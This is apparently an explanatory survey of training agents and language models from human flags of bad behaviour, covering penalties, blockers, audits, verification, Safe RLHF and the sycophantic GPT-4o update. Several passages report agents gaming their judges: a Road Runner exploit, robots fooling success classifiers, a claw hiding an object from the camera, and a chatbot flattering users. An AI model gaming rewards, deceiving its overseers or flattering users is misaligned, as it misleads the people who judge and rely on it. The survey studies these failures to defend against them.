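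The Pong blocker was much harder to get past. It stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden zone. But it only had to recognise a fixed area of the screen, which is a simpler concept than the many ways to run into a coyote. The three-page conference version by Saunders and colleagues covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it reports the successes but not the failure in Road Runner.

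### When to block and when to penalise

Blocking only works if the agent can still avoid the mistake at the last moment. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake just before an obstacle if it is moving slowly but not if it is moving fast. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games.

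There also has to be a safe action to use instead. In Pong, moving up is always safe, but a car in traffic has no single action that is safe in every situation.

The blocker also has to stay in place after training. The Pong agent in the table above still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes during training, and only the blocker prevented these catastrophes.

False alarms can do more harm when the classifier blocks actions than when it penalises them. The three-level tree for Snake, for example, fires when the snake turns to avoid its own body. With a mild penalty, turning is still better than dying, but if the tree blocked the turn, the snake would carry on and die.

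Abel and colleagues worked out a rule for blocking actions when a person can estimate every action's long-run value to within $\beta$ points. The rule blocks an action only if its estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one. It never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. Any action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. For example, if the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, the rule blocks actions whose estimates are more than 10 points below the highest, and no allowed action is more than 20 points worse than the best. The rule requires value estimates, which yes-or-no flags don't provide.

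A penalty can be enough if mistakes during training are harmless and people can tolerate a few afterwards. Abel and colleagues tested this in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with a large penalty for moving too fast. By the end of 400,000 actions, the penalised agent was performing almost as well as one that a program had blocked from speeding. Its total score over training was about five times worse, but that wouldn't matter in a simulator. Aurora, Traffic Control and Snake all meet both conditions, so a penalty was a reasonable choice for Carmel and Katz, but a robot learning near people does not meet them.

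### Penalising the approach to danger

If flagging a state just before a catastrophe is too late, the classifier has to flag states earlier. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) trains a separate network to predict whether the agent will reach a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The agent loses $\lambda F(s')$ for moving to state $s'$, where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability for that state. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and increases during training.

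One test was a game in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent soon learned to turn back in time, but with more training it forgot the danger and walked uphill wherever it was. Showing it past catastrophes more often didn't help.

The fear network avoids this because it has its own store of examples. States just before each catastrophe go into a danger set, earlier states go into a safe set, and every training batch takes half its examples from each. This means the network keeps training on dangerous states even after the agent has stopped visiting them. The agent still gets a penalty as it approaches the edge, so it can relearn the danger without falling off again. With this penalty, the agents on the hill stopped dying within 14 runs.

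The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to recover. Five steps were enough on the hill. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent often could not save the pole five steps before it fell, so Lipton and colleagues used 20.

They also proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, then the best policy under a penalty of weight $\lambda$ loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ of average reward per step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a weight of 0.5, as in their Atari experiments, the loss is at most 0.005. With the weight of 40 that they used on the hill, the limit would be 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. This result assumes a perfect fear network. A second result covers networks that make errors, and its limit on the loss shrinks as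 the network gets more training examples.

The penalty didn't reduce catastrophes in every game. In Seaquest, agents with the fear network scored higher than ordinary agents but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have found a strategy in which dying was worth the extra points. The games reported every lost life automatically. With human flags, each flagged step could replace a lost life, but the danger set would lack anything the reviewers missed.

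### Treating a takeover as a flag

People who supervise robots often take over the controls when something goes wrong, and each takeover can serve as a flag. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and needed no other reward.

Learning from a penalty for each takeover is easier than learning from what the person does after taking over. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a crash, but copying that would teach the car to brake late. The penalty teaches it to avoid situations in which the driver has to step in. On average, RLIF did two to three times better than the best methods that copied corrections, and its advantage grew when the corrections were poor. Most of these tests used simulated supervisors, but a person also supervised a real robot.

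RLIF needs takeovers to be more likely after bad actions, but people's timing is imprecise. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes half a second to react. The mistake happened five steps before the takeover, but the −1 goes to the last step before the takeover. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries some of the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts for about −0.81 at the step with the mistake, while the harmless last step gets the full −1.

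*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last step. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. But if the supervisor always reacts late, the largest penalty still goes to the wrong step. *GAINS* (2026) keeps a penalty of −1 on the last step but treats the timing as partly random. Its agent learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, which makes the estimates less sensitive to inconsistent takeovers.

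In all three methods, the agent gets no intervention penalty for a mistake the supervisor lets pass. If the supervisor gets tired and steps in less often, the agent's score improves even though its behaviour doesn't.

### How robots exploit success classifiers

Engineers who train robots often use a classifier for the opposite purpose, to recognise success and reward it. The dangerous error is then a false positive, which rewards the robot for something that only looks like success. Training can lead the agent to states that fool the classifier in this way, as Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *SERL*, their paper on a software package for robot learning.

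The simplest precaution is to look for such cases in advance. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives for some tasks and added them to the training data. This covers only the mistakes that people anticipate.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), or VICE, instead labels every state the agent visits as a failure, while people provide examples of success. If the agent keeps returning to a state that the classifier wrongly rewards, the classifier is soon trained on many examples of that state labelled as failures and stops rewarding it. The agent's real successes are labelled as failures too, but the human examples balance this out. In two simulated tasks, VICE did well while an ordinary classifier failed.

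In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a person labelled some of the robot's states during training. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the new state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the person said whether it was one. Asking about the states with the most uncertain ratings worked less well. States wrongly classified as successes have high ratings, and the agent is learning to reach highly rated states.

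They tested four versions on a real robot, with 80 examples of success per task and 25 to 75 questions in the versions that asked them. The table shows success over ten trials:

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

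The questions would also work for flags. A run that still scores highly after the penalties is either good or contains something the classifier missed, so such runs are useful to show people, as Gajcin and colleagues already do. VICE's other remedy is harder to transfer, because treating everything the retrained agent does as bad would also penalise its good behaviour.

New labels only help if engineers use them to update the classifier. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on comparisons, most of which a program supplied, and kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. They found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it and trained an agent without further feedback.

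Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoHIL* that engineers usually train a success classifier before the robot starts learning and then leave it fixed. Their method updates the classifier whenever a person confirms a success. The classifier's own predictions never count as confirmed successes, because otherwise one confident mistake could reinforce itself. A new version goes into use only if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. But frames without a confirmation count as failures, so the classifier underestimates success whenever people confirm late or forget to. Missing flags cause the same kind of bias in a classifier trained to detect undesirable behaviour.

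### A fault that grows while success rises

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Given one successful run and one failed run, Robometer scored the successful one higher 85% of the time. But when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54%, not much better than chance. The overall figure was high because in most failed runs the robot had achieved very little, and those were easy to recognise.

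Training raised the success rate from about 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of runs that opened the wrong drawer from about 14% to 25%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the task instead, success rose at least as much and the share of wrong-drawer runs barely changed. On a real robot, the agent opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer and 24.2% after.

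An approximate formula explains why both numbers rose. If training also discourages the agent from moving too far from its original policy, the new share of each kind of run is proportional to

$$\text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. As a rough calculation, give every run its group's average score and set $\beta$ to 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, close to the measured results. Wrong-drawer runs don't have to outscore successes to become more common. They only have to beat the average.

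This suggests a check before training. People sort a few hundred of the original agent's runs by outcome, and the engineer compares the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the runs that failure could replace. If the failure has the higher average, training will probably make it more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues tried this check in nine studies, and the prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions in advance. The check used 120 to 512 runs, while training an agent once used 5,040.

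For flags, an engineer could do the same with bad runs that the classifier misses, using the reward after penalties. This would work only for faults that the original agent already shows. The engineer couldn't have used it to predict the corner trick in Road Runner, which took 16 million frames to appear.

### Auditing the retrained agent

An audit should therefore use new human flags on the retrained agent's behaviour, including behaviour that the classifier passed. Suppose the classifier marks 100 of 10,000 steps as bad. Reviewers check all 100 and find that 50 are bad. They also check a random 1,000 of the other 9,900 and find 10 bad ones, which suggests about 99 among the 9,900. The agent took roughly 149 bad steps, and the classifier caught about a third of them.

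An estimate based on 10 bad steps is rough, and the number of missed ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 180. Reviewers can narrow the range by checking more steps. They should also check the highest-scoring runs, where exploits are most likely to appear, but leave those runs out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

Engineers have to keep the audit flags separate from the classifier's training data. Once they train the classifier on those flags, the agent can learn to avoid those particular flags too, and the next audit needs new ones. Choosing between agents causes a milder version of the same problem. If engineers audit 20 versions and keep the one with the fewest flags, some of its advantage is probably luck, so they should audit that version again on new recordings.

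One audit at the end of training may also come too late. The Road Runner agent looked safe for most of its training, so an early audit would have missed the problem and a late one wouldn't have shown when it began. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, proposes scoring the agent at every checkpoint with both its training classifier and several classifiers it never trained on. If only the training classifier's score improves, the agent has probably learned to exploit that classifier. For human flags, engineers could train the extra classifiers on labels from other reviewers. This is much cheaper than a human audit at every checkpoint, but it won't reveal a fault that all the classifiers miss.

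Engineers can also test the classifier directly by training another agent, like the one Saunders and colleagues used in Pong, to seek out the flagged behaviour. If people see that agent misbehave and the classifier doesn't flag it, they have found a gap before the real agent does.

People can also miss faults. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object, with a person judging its attempts on a screen. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Anyone flagging new attempts from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake, but a second angle would have shown that the claw was not holding the object.

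## Can the flagged concept be turned into a rule that can be checked?

A machine can use a written rule to check situations that nobody has recorded, whereas engineers can test a classifier only on examples. A decision tree trained on flags falls in between, because every path through it is a small rule. Carmel and Katz therefore ran a second set of experiments to see whether engineers could get a definition of the bad behaviour by reading the trees.

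### Reading a rule off the tree

Aurora's nine-level tree had two informative paths. On the first, any action above 0 is desirable. On the second, an action of 0 or below is undesirable if the sending ratio is below 1.195 at positions 2, 6, 8 and 9 of the ten-interval record (counting from 0) and its average over positions 1, 2 and 3 is below 1.2. If any of these conditions fails, the action is desirable.

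This rule is close to the criterion behind the labels, which was a ratio below 1.2 in all ten intervals, but it doesn't test positions 0, 4, 5 and 7. If half the packets at position 5 went unacknowledged, giving a ratio of 2, and the other nine ratios were 1, the network would count as near-perfect under the rule but not under the original criterion. The rule would therefore treat slowing down as a fault. The tree's high accuracy suggests that such states were rare in the recordings.

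In Traffic Control, Carmel and Katz started with the top three levels of a ten-level tree. Along one path, behaviour is undesirable when the east-to-west lane is empty, the north-to-south lane has cars near the junction, and the agent doesn't give north-south traffic a green light. This matches the original complaint but is too broad, because the green light might be going to a jammed left-turn lane. The deeper levels have to distinguish such cases. Carmel and Katz describe a five-level path, which checks several lanes in turn for cars and a green light, as a clear but partial formulation.

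Cutting a tree to a readable depth makes it less accurate, as with the three-level tree for Snake. If both labels had the same error rate, the full tree would mislabel about 17 of the 21,500 pairs and the three-level tree about 1,120. The three-level tree captures well the rule that a snake that keeps going straight is never at fault, but it mostly leaves out obstacles.

Readability also depends on the grammar. Snake's features had made the traffic tree twice as deep. In the reverse test, the first check in the Snake tree was whether the average of "apple above" and "apple to the right" was 0, a roundabout way of checking that the apple is in neither direction. An engineer who picks good features has already defined a fair part of the concept by working out which comparisons matter.

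Carmel and Katz themselves judged how readable the trees were, and they already knew the criteria. Someone who didn't know the criteria might have found the trees much harder to interpret.

### The comparison with VIPER

VIPER turns a trained agent's policy into a decision tree, mainly so that engineers can verify it. Carmel and Katz compared it with their own agents, retrained with a modifier of 0.1, over 100 runs:

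| | Traffic Control | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | VIPER about equal to the retrained agent or slightly higher, both above the original | All three close, with the retrained agent slightly ahead |
| Undesirable behaviour | Lowest in the retrained agent, highest in the original | Lowest in the retrained agent, highest in the original |
| Nodes in VIPER's tree | 3,139 | 241 |
| Nodes in the flag tree | 511 | 211 |

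Their summary of the comparison credits the retrained agents with higher rewards than VIPER in both cases, which contradicts their own traffic result.

The node counts aren't directly comparable either. VIPER's tree has to choose among four actions in every state, while the flag tree only has to recognise one fault, so it isn't surprising that the flag tree needed fewer nodes. The flag tree also used features designed for the task, and VIPER's used the raw inputs. In Snake, where the raw inputs were already easy to understand, the difference was small.

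Engineers can use VIPER's tree as the controller, so anything they establish about the tree is also true of the system they run. The flag tree lacks this advantage because it only describes what people objected to. The retrained agent is still a neural network, and nothing guarantees that it has stopped doing those things. About 40% of Aurora's needless slowdowns remained after retraining, although the flag tree could recognise nearly all of the labelled ones.

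### What formal verification adds

Formal verification checks the neural network itself. The engineer gives a precondition, which is a range of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every input in that range. The verifier then proves that the rule holds, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

One common method calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. As a made-up example, take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the rule that its output must never be negative:

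$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, 1-x), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 0.9.$$

The output is always 0.1, so the rule holds. But if the verifier treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, each can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1.1, which doesn't show whether the rule holds. If the verifier splits the input into ten pieces of width 0.1, then $h_1 + h_2$ is at least 0.9 in every piece, so the output is never negative. This proves the rule for every possible $x$, including values that nobody would have tested. A network with thirty inputs can need many more pieces, which is why verifiers run out of time.

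Aurora's tree would fit into this quite easily. Each test on the path compares a reading or an average with a threshold, so an engineer could use the path as the precondition and "the action is not negative" as the postcondition. Carmel and Katz don't report verifying any of their retrained agents. A proof also wouldn't reveal mistakes in the rule. If the rule has no test for position 5, the verifier will require the agent not to lower its rate even in states where slowing down might be right.

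### Writing the rules as scenarios

In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2025) started from written rules and verified the results. They trained small wheeled robots to reach a target without a map, using seven laser distance readings and the target's position. The trained robots had three bad habits: turning back and forth on the spot, turning the long way round, and turning away when the path to the target was clear.

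The researchers wrote a scenario for each habit, a small program that follows the robot's actions and can mark some of them as blocked. The scenario for long turns counts consecutive turns in the same direction. Each turn is 30 degrees, so the researchers set the limit at seven turns, or 210 degrees. During training, the robot can still take a blocked action, but it incurs a cost of 1. The Lagrangian method then tries to keep each kind of cost under its own limit.

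They changed the method so that the total weight of the penalties could never exceed that of the reward. This kept training from concentrating on the penalties, but it also capped the penalty at one point of reward per violation. The delivery robot from earlier needed a penalty of more than 2.439 to stay off the flower bed, so this version would have kept it off only if the engineers had scaled down all the rewards.

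The cap did no obvious harm here. The original robots showed the three habits about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, and the retrained ones almost never did. With only the rule against back-and-forth turning, the success rate rose from about 87% to 95%. Corsi and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. A small penalty preserved performance but left many violations, while a larger one reduced the violations but hurt performance.

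They then verified 60 original and 60 retrained policies, all of which had passed a cutoff of 85% success, with up to 36 hours for each check:

| Rule | Policies | Violation found | Rule proved | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turning | Original | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | Retrained | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | Original | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | Retrained | 0 | 41 | 19 |
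| No turning when the path is clear | Original | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | Retrained | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Retraining almost eliminated back-and-forth turning in the episode counts, but the verifier found that 22 of the 60 policies could still do it. An episode count shows how often the robot meets a situation that triggers the fault, while the verifier shows whether any such situation exists. Some of the 22 violations may need laser readings that no real room would produce. Others could occur in real rooms, but so rarely that testing would probably have missed them.

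A violation found in this way can also help fix the agent. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses such violations to correct both a trained agent and a model that judges its safety, without full retraining.

Rules about sequences can also depend on history that is missing from the agent's inputs, as with ITERS and the shop that ordered too often. The scenario counts the robot's past turns, but the robot's inputs cover only the present. Corsi and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

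They began much like someone flagging behaviour, by watching trained robots and noticing something wrong, and only then wrote it down. They did this for all three habits, so at least some faults that people find by watching are easy enough to define. They also mention that decision trees could replace scenarios in their method, while Carmel and Katz want to try replacing trees with scenarios.

### Starting again from the places where the agent failed

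Besides penalising an agent for breaking a rule, engineers can use the violations to choose where later training runs begin, as in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025). When a robot collides with something, the program takes the state just before the collision and puts a small range around every reading in it. Together, these ranges form a retrain area. If a similar area already exists, the program merges the two, so that ranges of 0.03 to 0.08 and 0.06 to 0.11 for the same reading become 0.03 to 0.11. The next run starts inside one of these areas with probability ε, and otherwise starts in the usual way. As training goes on, ε gets smaller.

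The agent therefore gets more practice in the situations it handled badly. This might also reduce the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found in Pong, but only while ε was still fairly high.

When Marzari and colleagues added ε-retrain to a standard Lagrangian method, the results varied by task. The share of training steps over the cost limit fell from 57% to 4% for one running robot and from 33% to 0 for another. It hardly changed for a robot finding its way around obstacles (46% to 44%), and it rose from 44% to 59% on a power grid. Every version met the limits by the end of training, and the Lagrangian versions without ε-retrain earned more reward on the two running robots. The main benefit for those robots was therefore fewer violations during training, which matters little if the training happens in a simulator.

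They also used a verifier to measure the share of a retrain area in which the trained policy would choose a speed that causes a collision. They did this for four training algorithms in three areas, and ε-retrain gave the lower share in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the third area, the share fell from 0.59% to 0.22% with one algorithm but rose from 0.8% to 1% with another. These are shares of a region of possible inputs, not the robot's chances of crashing in use, and they cover only three small regions, which came from the ε-retrain runs.

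ε-retrain needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a signal for each violation. A flag classifier could supply the signal, but its false alarms would create retrain areas too, and the agent would spend time practising in places where it had done nothing wrong.

### Corrections from people who don't program

The rules described so far came from researchers. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) instead asked 28 people recruited online, most with little or no programming experience, to correct a simulated kitchen robot. The robot had failed because its kitchen had changed. One task had no tomato slices, another had no wheat flour, and in the third the robot got stuck on a carpet. The participants explained what had gone wrong and suggested a rule to prevent it.

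The researchers turned some of the answers into shields. A shield restricts or replaces the agent's actions, much like the blocker Saunders and colleagues trained, but it follows an explicit rule instead of a classifier's prediction. One shield replaced fetching a tomato slice with fetching a whole tomato and chopping it. Another swapped wheat flour for almond flour, and the third ruled out any move onto carpet. Retraining was 30% faster on average with the tomato shield. Without the carpet shield, the agent learned the coffee task only when the researchers added a penalty for stepping on the carpet, and it then took 25% more episodes than with the shield.

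On average, 77% of participants understood the failure. For the three tasks, 71%, 61% and 61% gave a correct repair. Even those who gave a correct repair struggled to formalise it as a rule using visual programming blocks.

The wrong answers caused two kinds of problems. One person suggested fetching a plate and then a tomato slice, which trapped the robot in an endless loop by sending it back to the action that had just failed. This mistake is easy to detect because the shield keeps firing. Another person told the robot to go one tile down, one right and one up. This got it past the carpet in that kitchen, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the correct shield. In a different kitchen, the same detour could take the robot further from its goal. This problem did not show up in the reward, so van Waveren and colleagues suggest trying each shield in several layouts.

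They also grouped the answers by wording to see whether a program could pick out the incorrect ones. The grouping placed 52 of the 55 correct answers properly but put 11 of the 29 incorrect ones with them, so a person would still have to check the rules before the robot used them.

These failures had obvious causes, and a single sentence was enough to fix each one. The study shows that many people without training can state a simple rule, but not that they could do so for a car that changes lanes a bit too often.

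### A test the agent has to pass

A person may be able to measure a fault without having a rule for every state. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general method on this, and it is probably the best argument for writing a definition down. The user chooses a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, set up so that anything above 0 is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

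$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm $a$ returns.

The probability refers to the data. With $\delta = 0.05$, if many teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would get an unacceptable policy. How often a policy may misbehave depends on $g$, not on $\delta$.

To achieve this, the algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to test it. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that $g$ is at most 0, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a policy. The test works out an upper bound on $g$, for example with Student's t-test:

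$$U = \bar z + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $m$ independent estimates of $g$, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a standard value from the t-distribution. The candidate passes if $U \le 0$.

Suppose people will accept a fault in at most 10% of runs, so $g$ is the share of bad runs minus 0.1. The candidate misbehaves in 6% of its test runs, and $\delta$ is 0.05:

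| Test | Runs | Bad runs | Upper bound on $g$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 50 | 3 | +0.017 | No solution found |
| t-test | 200 | 12 | −0.012 | Policy returned |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 200 | 12 | +0.047 | No solution found |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 1,000 | 60 | −0.001 | Policy returned |

Hoeffding's inequality needs more data than the t-test because it assumes only that the estimates are independent and lie within a known range. The t-test also assumes that their average is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it has the full guarantee, and quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation like the t-test's.

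They tested the method on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, where the policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal. A new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial treatment. A comparison algorithm that had a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward, but no safety test, often proposed treatments that broke this requirement. The algorithm with the test never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with between one and five months of data. A penalty discourages bad behaviour, but training can still produce a bad policy. The test rejects such a policy when there is too little evidence that it meets the requirement.

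The guarantee holds only if the test data represent the situations the agent will meet later and play no part in choosing the candidate. An engineer who keeps retraining until a policy passes the same test loses the guarantee. If ten unacceptable candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The engineer also needs a safe fallback for when no policy passes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policies it returns but can't regulate a policy that another algorithm has already trained.

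### When nobody has the definition

People use flags because they don't have a definition, so asking them for $g$ may seem to miss the point. Thomas and colleagues partly answer this. In their reinforcement learning version, the user only needs to recognise bad behaviour, and can score a run −1 if it contains any and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is then

$$g = (\text{share of bad runs, new policy}) - (\text{share of bad runs, old policy}),$$

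and people can provide it by flagging whole runs. They still have to know what to look for, because the method doesn't cover undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

This suggests using a classifier for retraining and people for the final test. Retraining needs a judgement on every step, which only a classifier can provide, but the final test may need just a few hundred runs, which people could review themselves. The test would be the audit from the previous section with a pass mark added. The guarantee would then be about what those reviewers flag, so a fault they consistently miss wouldn't count as a failure.

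If the classifier also does the flagging in the test, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined a safety test of this kind with a cost model learned from human judgements. In 30 trials, the method never returned a model whose cost was over the limit, but the same learned cost model measured that cost. An agent that behaves badly in a way the cost model misses could pass such a test at any confidence level.

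The other option is to treat the learned tree as a draft of the missing definition. Carmel and Katz suggest that an expert could inspect Aurora's thresholds and adjust them. Criticising a specific draft is easier than starting from nothing. But the draft would also contain whatever the flags left ambiguous, and the study by Siu and colleagues suggests that people aren't good at spotting such problems by reading formulas.

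Showing the expert cases would probably work better than showing the formula. For Aurora, one case would be the network with a single bad reading at position 5. If the expert thinks slowing down is reasonable there, the rule needs another test. The verifier can supply more cases. Each violation it finds means that either the agent or the rule is wrong, and a person who can recognise the fault can decide which. Nobody has tested this procedure with a concept that people had failed to define.

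A rule can be useful without covering the whole concept. Engineers might disagree about a sending ratio of 1.15 but all agree that Aurora shouldn't slow down when every packet arrives and delays are flat. They could write a rule for that case, verify the retrained network against it, and rely on human flags for the disputed cases.

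## Do flags work the same way for language models?

Developers can put a language model through the same loop as Aurora. The state is the conversation or task so far, and the action is the model's next reply or a tool call, such as running a program. The flag comes from a paid labeller, a user who clicks a thumbs-down button, or a second language model that acts as a judge.

Classifying text is much harder, though, because whether it is harmful depends on meaning and context. "That sounds like a great plan" is a fine reply to someone planning a picnic but a dangerous one to someone planning to stop their medication. A grammar of averages and differences, like the one Carmel and Katz wrote for Aurora, couldn't separate the two. Developers therefore tend to use another language model as the classifier, but they can't read its rule the way an engineer reads a short decision tree.

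Most flags also apply to whole replies. A model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, but Chittepu and colleagues explain that training on human feedback traditionally treats the reply as a single step with a single reward. If a 400-word answer contains one bad sentence of 15 words, the penalty covers the other 385 words too. When an agent makes 200 tool calls before handing in its work, the full credit assignment problem returns, because one flag on the result doesn't identify which calls were at fault.

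### Separate scores for help and harm

The standard method for training language models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) objected to asking for a single choice. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a labeller who can pick only one reply has to decide how much helpfulness and safety each matter.

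Their labellers flagged a reply as unsafe if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference, but they still disagreed often.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the flags. If people ranked reply $a$ as more harmful than reply $b$, the cost model's loss for that pair is

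$$L = -\log\sigma(C_a - C_b) - \log\sigma(s_a C_a) - \log\sigma(s_b C_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C$ is a reply's estimated cost and $s$ is +1 for a flagged reply and −1 for an unflagged one. The first term pushes $a$'s cost above $b$'s. The other two push flagged replies above zero and unflagged ones below it. Suppose people flag both an insult and a death threat. The flags only put both costs above zero, while the ranking puts the threat higher. This extra detail seems to matter, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

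They then trained the language model with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while the average cost is over a limit. Ideally every reply would have a cost below zero, but training can't guarantee that, and an average lets safe replies make up for harmful ones. For example, four refusals at −3 and one dangerous answer at +10 average −0.4, which passes. The method therefore has an adjustable margin. With a margin of 1, the average has to be below −1, so these five replies fail.

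Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and went through the cycle three times. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training set. In the final evaluation, labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the retrained model's. The model's helpfulness rating from human judges also rose by 364 Elo points, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of that size means people would prefer its reply to the original's about 89% of the time.

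People both supplied the flags and counted the bad behaviour afterwards, unlike in most of the game and robot experiments. But the labellers used 14 written categories, and many of the test prompts targeted those categories. The method also covered only one question and one reply at a time, so the result gives little evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Dai and colleagues also made a comparison that Carmel and Katz didn't, trying seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a penalty that adjusted itself during training. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged the results.

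### Adding a margin for chance

Chittepu and colleagues add a final safety test in the style of Thomas and colleagues to this scheme, and also make the limit stricter during training:

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $K$ depends on the confidence required and the amount of data. As an example, take a limit of 0, a standard deviation of 4, training batches of 64 replies, a final test on 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence. With the settings Chittepu and colleagues used, $K$ is about 0.69, so training aims for an average cost below about −2.75. The final test requires only about −0.08. The large margin is deliberate. Training checks many versions of the model against the same data, and some of them will look safe by chance.

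On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated this method's reply less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. It rated this method's reply more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. The difference in harmlessness is small enough that much of it could be due to chance.

The safety test's guarantee assumes that people will send the model the same kinds of prompts after release as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. This makes the assumption less reliable for a chatbot than for a warehouse robot, since the boxes a robot handles don't change in response to its training.

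Other researchers have changed different parts of the scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images as input, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes.

### When users do the flagging

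On April 25th, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward for this update. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28th.

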